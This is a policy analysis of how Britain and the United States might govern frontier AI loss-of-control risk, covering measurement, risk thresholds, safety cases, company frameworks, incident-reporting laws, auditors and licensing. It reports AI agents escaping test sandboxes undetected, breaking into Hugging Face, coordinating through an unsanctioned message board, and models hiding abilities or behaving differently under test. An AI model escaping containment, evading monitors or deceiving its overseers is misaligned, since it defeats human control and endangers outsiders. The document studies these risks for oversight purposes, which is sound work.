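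There is no accepted method for measuring the dangers of loss of control and recursive self-improvement. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law clause by clause. OpenAI wants developers to evaluate both dangers and CAISI to develop the methods later. Khan argues that a duty to monitor something nobody can yet define cannot bind anyone. She cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years later, officials still had not settled on a definition of the incidents that companies must report.

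Some people conclude that legislation should wait. A poor measure of safety can do harm, because developers will train their models to score well on it and the public will mistake a good score for safety. Khan's own worry is that Congress could displace the state laws before the federal methods exist, which would remove the old rules before the new ones work.

Others reply that companies have little reason to develop an inconvenient measure until a law requires one. In 1970 Congress ordered cuts of about 90 per cent in the main pollutants from new cars by 1975, although carmakers had no proven way to achieve them. The government postponed the full cuts, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975. The EU's AI Act is a less encouraging example, because it relies on detailed technical standards that the European standards bodies failed to finish by their 2025 deadline.

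A fine or a ban would require a clear threshold for recursive self-improvement, and Khan is right that nobody can define one today. A duty to record and report could work with a much less precise measure. Anthropic has already published its estimate of the share of its research that AI leads, and a legislature could require comparable figures from every developer and tighten the definitions as the figures came in.

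Officials have also made some progress since Khan wrote. In October, NIST's CAISI, the National Security Agency and the civilian cyber defence agency CISA defined a "control incident" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The term covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that breach its operator's limits. It excludes actions that an outsider tricked the agent into taking. The definition is broad enough to include the attack on Hugging Face, which the strictest definitions of loss of control would leave out. It helps people count failures after they happen, but it does not measure how close a model is to causing one.

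### How much risk is tolerable

Regulators in other dangerous industries set numerical limits on risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for a member of the public. It is stricter about large accidents, and regards a chance above 1 in 5,000 a year of an accident that kills 50 people as intolerable. Aircraft makers have to show that a failure that would destroy the plane would happen less than about once in a billion flying hours.

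Neither Britain nor the United States has set a limit on the acceptable risk of losing control of AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, puts the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds first among ten gaps in the British system. The MPs want the government to make these decisions and answer to Parliament for them. Some experts fear a much higher risk than existing limits allow for other hazards. Evan Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. That is about 1 per cent a year, roughly fifty times the limit for an accident that kills 50 people.

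A numerical limit on the chance of catastrophe would be hard to enforce because a developer could easily produce a reassuring estimate. Limits on behavior that testers can observe, such as how often an agent gets past its monitor, would be easier to enforce, although someone would still have to decide how they relate to the chance of catastrophe.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary document from January 2023, is the best-known American standard. It organises the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It helps an organisation find its risks and assign responsibility for them, but leaves the organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable. Colorado's 2024 AI law nevertheless offered companies a legal defence for following the framework. Letting each organisation choose its own tolerance makes sense for a bank that will bear most of the losses if its chatbot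 goes wrong, but much less sense for a frontier developer, because outsiders would bear most of the harm.

Britain's 2023 principles are more general still. The five principles are safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and the ability to contest decisions and obtain redress. The government asked existing regulators to apply them but gave them no statutory force. This approach might work for AI in medical devices, which already have a regulator, but no British regulator supervises the training of frontier models. In 2024 a House of Lords committee called for "accredited standards and common auditing methods" as an immediate priority, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*.

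### Safety cases

Even with an agreed limit, a developer would have to show that its model stays within it, and testing alone can rarely do that. If a model passes all of *n* independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and showing one below 1 in a million takes about three million. This also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

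Engineers in other fields write safety cases, which combine tests with reasoning about the whole system. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required every offshore operator to write a safety case and have a regulator accept it. The operator has to explain why its own installation is safe, not just show that it followed a list of rules.

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues described four arguments a developer could make that an AI model is safe: that it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, that it would not try, or that other AI systems that have earned people's trust judge it to be safe. Developers could once rely on the first argument, but that is much harder now that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into a network with no planted weaknesses, so they increasingly have to argue from their safeguards.

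AISI researchers and others sketched such a case in 2025 for an agent that a company uses internally. In a simplified version with invented figures, the claim might be that, while staff use the agent, the chance that it secretly copies its own weights out of the company is below 1 in 1,000. The argument has three steps, each with its own evidence.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | How it could fail |
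|---|---|---|
| A hostile copy of the agent would get past the safeguards in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts | Testers train a copy to escape, and the monitor catches all of its 3,000 attempts | The copy hides its ability, or the testers train it badly |
| The safeguards work as well in daily use as in the test | The monitor and network limits are the same, and engineers check them every week | Staff give the agent new tools or wider access |
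| The company shuts the agent down the first time it catches an attempt | A written policy and regular shutdown drills | Managers dismiss the alarm because the work is urgent |

Together these steps support the claim even if the agent is very likely to try to escape, because its first attempt either succeeds or leads the company to stop using it. The claim depends heavily on this shutdown rule. If the company let the agent continue after each alarm and it made 500 attempts, the same test result would be compatible with a 39 per cent chance of an escape. A company also could not make the claim if its protection were comparable to the weakest sandbox AISI used to test Claude Mythos 5.2, where about 16 per cent of all runs ended in an undetected escape.

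The evidence becomes harder to obtain as models become more capable than the people who test them. Human testers use attacks they know, so 3,000 failed attempts prove little if a more capable model could find a better method that nobody has thought of. Developers can use advanced AI as the attacker, but then they have to establish that it is attacking as well as it can, and it may cause damage itself. NIST, NSA and CISA advise using AI this way only where stray actions could not harm critical systems. The monitors' reliability is also uncertain, because many of the techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood, according to the AI Security Institute.

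A bad safety case can be worse than none, because it makes people stop looking for hazards. In 2006 a fire destroyed an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people responsible for it had assumed from the start that the plane was safe. A developer eager to release a model would be tempted to make the same assumption, so someone with no stake in the release needs to look for flaws in the safety case.

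### The companies' own frameworks

The safety frameworks that companies have written for themselves are currently the closest thing to a common standard for frontier models. The British government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit (UK government, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, 2023). At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point.

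Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The report's first edition found that all the frameworks it studied set thresholds for what a model can do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks, replicating without human help or automating AI research. When a model crosses a threshold, the company is supposed to strengthen its security and safeguards.

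These frameworks affect what companies do, as OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 showed. But OpenAI itself had decided what level of hacking ability counted as "critical", and later judged that its protections were good enough for a release. A company can also rewrite its framework. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, so competition could weaken its safety policy. Some laws now require developers to publish a framework, but leave most of its content to the company.

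### What the two governments are writing

The October guidance on control incidents, the most practical American text so far, sets out ten voluntary practices for preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers give agents only the access they need, send network traffic through a monitored gateway, and confirm that containment works before restarting an agent after an incident. They also recommend limiting agents to intended channels of communication, a safeguard that failed in July when OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board. The agencies advise companies to score the severity of incidents but leave a common scale to future work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants, also lists evidence collection and information sharing as unfinished.

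CAISI's mandate does not obviously prioritise human control of AI. According to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It is also supposed to help ensure American "dominance" of international standards, so a British-led standard may face an American rival.

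The AI Security Institute (AISI) set out its own plans on 12 October in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It wants to work with developers on best practice that could later feed into formal standards, focusing particularly on risks that arise while a model is in development. It is "not seeking to mandate requirements". The next day, Britain and Canada agreed to collaborate on technical standards (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026).

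On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards "for discussion" before the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December. AISI had apparently not done so by 5 December. The promised text sounds like a starting point for talks that Burnham hopes will lead to a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. A formal ISO standard typically takes about three years. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States planned to press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. A voluntary standard needs no new body, so the two positions may be compatible.

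AISI can also spread its methods less formally, through its evaluation tools, which AI safety non-profits around the world already use (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). When enough testers use the same software, it becomes a standard in practice before any committee approves it.

### The companies' influence

The developers want to write standards too. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were considering a self-regulatory body for AI safety (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). It would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA has power because the law requires most brokers to join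 and a federal agency oversees its rules. Unless Congress gave the new authority similar backing, a developer that disliked one of its rules could leave.

There is a good argument for involving AI companies in setting standards. They employ most of the people who understand frontier models, and a standard written without them might require tests that don't work. They could also agree on a standard faster than Congress or Parliament. But the companies have an interest in tests they can pass, and perhaps in tests that smaller rivals cannot afford. The Lords committee warned in 2024 of a "real and growing" risk that the industry would capture its regulators, according to SCL.

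The companies have their most lasting influence through measurement. Khan writes that "whoever defines the RSI [recursive self-improvement] benchmark defines what counts as dangerous". Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would formally be the author of the methods, but it would develop them with the companies and rely partly on the companies' own measurements. Khan would accept the companies' help if the methods were public, independent experts validated them and the public body kept the final say over the text. She also wants rules on conflicts of interest, since a government evaluator will have to hire people from the companies it evaluates.

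Those protections would require a public body with enough expertise to disagree with the companies. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, but Khan expects the cost of computing to limit it less than the shortage of specialists, whom the companies can pay far more. With its current very small staff, CAISI would struggle to check the methods the companies propose, let alone write better ones.

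## Duties to disclose, report incidents and accept audits

A legislature can require developers to disclose their precautions before it has settled how to measure loss of control. The lightest laws on frontier AI leave the technical decisions to the company but require it to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Newer proposals would add outside audits and protection for staff who raise concerns. The company still does not need permission to train or release a model.

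### The American laws and bills

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report to the Commerce Department. They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and the results of their safety tests, including tests of whether the model could copy itself. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government collect information from industries that matter to national defence. Critics thought this stretched a law written for the Korean War. The department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

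A statute is harder to undo. California passed the first one aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described its successor, SB 53, as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

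*California SB 53* (2025), available in full from AGORA, requires every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a short report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. Every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, so officials learn something about models that the public may never see.

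SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and only large developers face the penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law but could not be fined under it.

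New York's legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a law closer to California's. She signed the act that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act requires no outside audits, has no whistleblower protections, and limits fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

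New York's legislators did win a shorter reporting deadline than California's. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), developers in New York will have 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believe it has happened. California gives them 15 days and requires a report only once an incident has definitely happened. If engineers see suspicious traffic on 1 March and confirm on 11 March that an incident caused it, California's deadline is 26 March. New York's is 4 March, provided the traffic alone was enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident had happened.

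The main proposals in Congress come from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 4 June 2026 they published a discussion draft of a wide-ranging Great American AI Act. One safety group complained that it did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July they introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. This bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers by size.

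| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending in 36 months | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending in 36 months | Also pay a licensed verification organisation for continuing assessment |

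The heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both financial tests. A company with plenty of investment but no product, like Safe Superintelligence in 2025, could therefore be required to report incidents but not to have a safety framework. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though developers need less and less computing power to build a model with a given level of ability.

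Trahan has since revised the bill. On 19 November she released a section-by-section summary of the new version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

### An escape that hurts nobody

Suppose an agent at a large American developer escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's computer. It looks around, but it damages nothing, injures nobody and stops when engineers end the run. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was more serious, but it also injured nobody.

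Under SB 53, a developer would probably not have to report a quiet break-in that injured no one. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes "death or bodily injury". The law also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, but the threshold for that is 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, far more than the harm from one such break-in.

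SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and it does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. If the agent in the example disguised its traffic to fool the monitor, the state could argue that the rule applies, but simply finding and using an open connection would not be deception.

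New York's original bill would have covered more of these cases. It counted a model acting without a user's request as a safety incident if this was evidence of an increased risk of serious harm. The rewritten act follows California in requiring actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). New York's short reporting deadline will therefore apply only to a narrow class of events.

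The federal proposals drop the injury requirement. The June draft would have given developers 15 days to report a loss of control to CAISI, but it had no rule on deception. The FRONTIER Act covers both and shortens the deadline to 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred. Developers would report to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. Each day a report is late would be a separate violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million.

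Even so, the July bill leaves unclear whether this escape counts as a "loss of control", because it never defines the term. The strictest international definition would exclude the escape, while the EU's looser one would probably include it. Congress could borrow the broad definition of a "control incident" that American agencies published in October, but that would produce many more reports. AISI's July test of Claude Mythos 5 alone might have produced nine, one for each run that affected real outsiders.

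In Britain the developer would not have to tell anyone. Britain has no statute on frontier AI, and the companies' agreements with AISI are voluntary. General law mostly puts reporting duties on the victim. If the break-in exposed personal data and was likely to put people at risk, the organisation responsible for the data would have 72 hours to inform the data protection regulator, which could fine it up to £8.7 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover for failing to do so. Operators of essential services must report serious disruption to their systems, but this agent caused none. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime for a person to knowingly gain unauthorised access, which is hard to apply to an escaped agent, and it does not oblige anyone to report the crime. Developers also have no duty to tell the new National Agentic Security Unit about their own rogue agents.

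| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Is the harmless escape reportable? | Recipient and deadline | Highest penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order | Revoked in January 2025 | Only as part of routine test results | Commerce Department; no deadline for incidents | $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful refusal |
| SB 53 | In force | No, unless the deception rule applies | Office of Emergency Services; 15 days | $1 million per violation |
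| RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | No, unless the deception rule applies | Department of Financial Services; 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, if it counts as loss of control | CAISI; 15 days | $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Introduced in the House | Yes, if it counts as loss of control | Under secretary of commerce; 72 hours | $1 million a day |
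| Trahan's November revision | Summary released | Depends on the wording of the full text | Depends on the full text | Depends on the full text |
| UK law | No AI statute | No | Nobody | None |

If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both state laws and both federal proposals would cut the deadline to 24 hours. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act would require the developer to notify the owner of the computer its agent broke into. Both accept reports from the public, so the owner could report the incident, but would have to discover it first.

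### Staff who raise the alarm

A reporting duty is weak if nobody outside the company can tell when it has failed to report. Suppose a large developer conceals a reportable escape for a year and thinks the government has a 10 per cent chance of finding out. Its expected penalty for a single violation of SB 53 is at most $100,000, although the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the state laws do not say how to count a continuing violation, so a state could try to claim for several. Under the FRONTIER Act, daily penalties could reach $365 million over the year, for an expected penalty of up to $36.5 million. The chance of discovery depends heavily on whether employees feel able to talk.

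In 2024, employees of AI companies had good reason not to speak up about dangers they saw at work. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. Ordinary American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report lawbreaking, and the dangers that worried the signatories did not involve breaking the law.

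SB 53 protects an employee who reports a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the company has broken a law. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This matters because an employer can nearly always offer another reason for a dismissal.

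But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on making models faster and notices an escape has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with authority to act, but not to newspapers.

The June draft in Congress would have protected AI employees who report violations of federal AI law. The July bill left out this protection, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises it for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. Employees could use the bill's confidential reporting channel for the public, but it would not protect their jobs.

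British law is broader on this point. Since 1998 it has protected workers who disclose, in the public interest, that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if their employer has broken no law. The protection is strongest when they report the danger to their employer or to an official regulator for the subject, but Britain has no regulator for training frontier models.

### Private verifiers with a public licence

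The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit of large developers checks whether each company followed its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. For very large developers, the bill adds an independent verification organisation, a licensed private body that judges whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough.

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, argues that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI. Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Clark was then OpenAI's policy director and later co-founded Anthropic. The paper proposes that the government set a goal, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve it. Every AI company would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government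 would withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients missed the goal.

Legislators in several states have considered outside checks on AI developers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed a bill under which the attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models, after deciding whether each body's plan ensured acceptable mitigation of risk. Virginia considered a licensing scheme but decided in 2026 to study the idea instead, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Illinois legislators that year passed SB 315, which requires outside audits of large developers but does not license the auditors.

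Under the FRONTIER Act, the new under secretary would license the verifiers, and each very large developer would choose one and pay it. The verifier could demand unredacted documents and records, access to systems, and interviews with staff, and it would examine both internal use of models and public releases. The company could impose reasonable security rules, but the verifier would have to disclose any material limits on what it saw. At least every six months, the verifier would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so that the company could not soften the findings first. The company would then have 14 days to say what it would fix, and the verifier would have seven more to say whether that was enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could order the company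 to suspend the model. The public would get a redacted report.

The verifiers would apply a surprisingly permissive standard, under which a developer passes if the "anticipated benefits" of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk. A model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage would pass if its expected benefits exceeded $100 billion. Those benefits may go to different people from those who bear the risk. Experts in computer security also have no special skill in forecasting a model's benefits, and the developer would supply most of the optimistic estimates.

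Clark and Hadfield's plan works best where failures are frequent and small. A government can compare private regulators by counting their clients' car crashes, but not by counting catastrophic losses of control, which it hopes will never happen. Reports of smaller incidents would help it compare them, which is a good reason to make the reports detailed and give them to the licensing office.

The verifiers would also have a conflict of interest familiar from accounting. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron, more than half of it for work other than auditing. It approved accounts that hid enormous debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit and created a public board to inspect audit firms, but companies still pay their own auditors.

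An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when companies don't choose their own auditors. Factories there used to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported it as just below the legal limit when it was above. In a two-year trial, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team check some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that should have failed, and the factories cut their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

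The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary order a new assessment to check an earlier one, which is the equivalent of the second team. It also requires rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly report to Congress on whether the verifiers are independent. But it leaves out random assignment and central payment, and the conflict could be worse here than in accounting. Only a handful of companies would count as very large. If there were five, a verifier that lost one as a client would lose a fifth of its market. Congress could remove most of the pressure to please developers by collecting a fee from them to pay the verifiers and letting the under secretary assign the verifiers.

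The bill would make verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless the suit is brought for someone who was killed or seriously injured and wilful misconduct is proved. Without some protection, insurers might all refuse to cover verifiers, and firms might all refuse the job. But with this much immunity, their main reason to be careful would be the risk of losing their licence, and the office that decides whether to revoke it would need enough experts to recognise bad work. The July text gives the office no money for this beyond registration fees, which cover the cost of the register.

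The timetable is slow too. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the rules. Once the first available verifier got its licence, very large developers would have a year to hire one, and the first report could take another six months. With the time needed to process licences, more than two years could pass between the president's signature and the first assessment.

### Should federal law replace state law?

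Preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws, has caused more argument than any of these duties. Its supporters start from reasonable concerns. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so a strict rule in one state in effect also governs people who cannot vote there. A company facing an emergency should not have to send different reports to several states under different definitions. Frontier AI also affects national security and foreign policy, which are federal responsibilities.

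Opponents answer that Congress has passed no frontier AI law to replace the state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September 2026. States can also try different rules and learn from one another, as New York did when it set a shorter deadline than California's. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she wrote that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI".

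The first attempt at preemption was a 2025 proposal in Congress to ban states from regulating AI for ten years, without offering federal rules in return. The Senate voted 99–1 that July to drop it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered burdensome and withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

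Obernolte and Trahan proposed a bargain in which states lose some of their powers and developers accept federal duties. Their June draft would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. The July bill is narrower and displaces only state rules on incident reporting, outside audits and disclosure of catastrophic risks. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce laws that do not single out AI developers. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes auditing of frontier AI, had disliked the June draft. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, she called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, called it "the best proposal (so far)" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*).

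The narrower clause has no expiry date, though, and it has two other gaps that the drafters could easily close. First, it would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and the government would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports. Until then, neither the old state duties nor the new federal ones would operate. Second, the clause covers every AI developer, while the federal duties cover only those above 10²⁶ operations. A state could not demand catastrophic-risk disclosures or incident reports from a developer below that level, even if its model became as dangerous as today's best models.

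SB 53 contains a simpler solution to duplicate reporting. It lets California designate a federal rule at least as strict as its own, so that a developer that follows the federal rule also satisfies the state's. A single federal channel for reporting incidents makes sense because an escaped agent will not stay in one state, and Congress could create one this way without abolishing state rules. Companies would still face different state rules on audits and frameworks.

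The bill will also lapse if it does not pass before the new Democratic Congress takes office in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to start again. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that after the attack on Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, wanted to add rules on containing models and pressed for a committee vote in September. That month LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee.

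Democrats will then be able to choose which bills advance, and some have already proposed stronger measures. In October a House Democrat published a draft bill to make it easier to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If the parties cannot agree, the state laws stay in force, which suits opponents of preemption better than its supporters. Republicans and the companies may therefore have to offer more than they did in July.

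### Whether disclosure changes anything

The most obvious objection is that publishing a safety plan does not prevent the release of a dangerous model. In an earlier analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said that SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' safety plans. A company could legally publish a weak framework, follow it and release a model that most experts thought unsafe. It could also weaken a good framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

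The law may even encourage vague commitments, because once a state can fine a company for breaking its own promises, the company's lawyers will want fewer and looser ones. In an early example of the problem, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with that level of hacking ability. OpenAI denied it, and said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. OpenAI had written the disputed passage itself. Still, without SB 53 the attorney general would have had no say in the dispute.

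There is no public record that California had fined anyone under SB 53 by early December 2026, or that any developer had filed an incident report. This is weak evidence that nothing happened, because the law keeps the reports confidential. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymized annual summary, so the public will not learn which models were involved (Johnson, 2025). New York's first summary is due in 2028. Secrecy encourages frank reports and protects details that a hacker could use, but it also prevents disclosure from working in one of the main ways it is supposed to, by letting customers and investors avoid careless companies.

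Evidence from other industries is mixed. Los Angeles made restaurants display hygiene grades from 1998, and an analysis by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness then fell by 20 per cent. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues showed that a huge salmonella outbreak across southern California just before the change explained the result, since admissions also fell in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Diners also have a personal reason to read the grade, whereas someone who buys a useful AI model bears only a tiny share of the risk that it escapes.

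Disclosure laws could also fail in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that being made to publish a statement about catastrophic risk is similar, although reporting an accident is much closer to the factual disclosures that courts usually allow. The July bill does not specify what happens to its preemption clause if a court strikes down the federal duties, so states might still be barred from imposing their own.

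Reports are most useful to officials, who can combine them. One company may dismiss an agent's use of a hidden message board as a curiosity, but an office that receives four such reports in a month can warn every developer. The office would also need to ask questions, because a report filed within 72 hours will often be incomplete. OpenAI's first public statements about its July incident, for example, turned out to understate it badly. Under the July bill, the office could decide by regulation what a report must contain and could order a new assessment of a very large developer. It could not search developers' records or make their engineers answer questions.

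## Government approval before release

A disclosure law lets a company release any model it likes, as long as it files the required reports. Under licensing, the company would first need the government's permission, and to get it would have to persuade officials that the model is safe enough. Under most other laws, officials have to show that a product is dangerous before they can act against it.

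A company applying for a licence would probably submit a safety case, its own test results and an account of how it protects the model's weights, and give officials access to the model so that they could run their own tests. An agency would judge the application against a standard set by law. It could grant the licence, with or without conditions (for example, that the safeguards against hacking stay on), or refuse and explain why. After a refusal the company could fix the faults and apply again, or appeal to a court. If an approved model later turned out to be dangerous, the agency could withdraw the licence.

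The law also has to settle what happens when the agency doesn't answer in time. Usually the company must keep waiting, so a shortage of staff at the agency delays releases. A legislature can instead let the company go ahead after a fixed period unless officials object, but then an understaffed agency will let through systems it hasn't had time to review fully.

### Medicines and reactors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can block a new medicine at two points. Before first giving the medicine to people, a company must send the agency its laboratory results and a plan for the trial. The trial may start after 30 days unless the agency orders a hold. Before selling the medicine, the company must provide evidence from controlled trials that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. That review usually takes most of a year. In 1960 and 1961, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly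 refused to approve thalidomide because the evidence of its safety was too weak. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them in countries that had allowed its sale.

Drug approval is a poor model for AI in several ways. A trial can predict what a pill will do because the pill is the same chemical in the trial and in the pharmacy, but frontier models recognise many of their tests and may behave differently in them. Regulators also weigh a medicine's benefits against its risks for a particular disease, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses. And a year-long review would take longer than the commercial life of most frontier models.

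Nuclear power is a closer comparison to AI in one respect, because the people at risk from an accident are mostly not the customers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses the construction and operation of reactors. The applicant submits an analysis of how the plant would respond to failures such as a loss of coolant, and the commission judges whether the design gives the public "adequate protection". The commission then keeps inspectors at the plant permanently.

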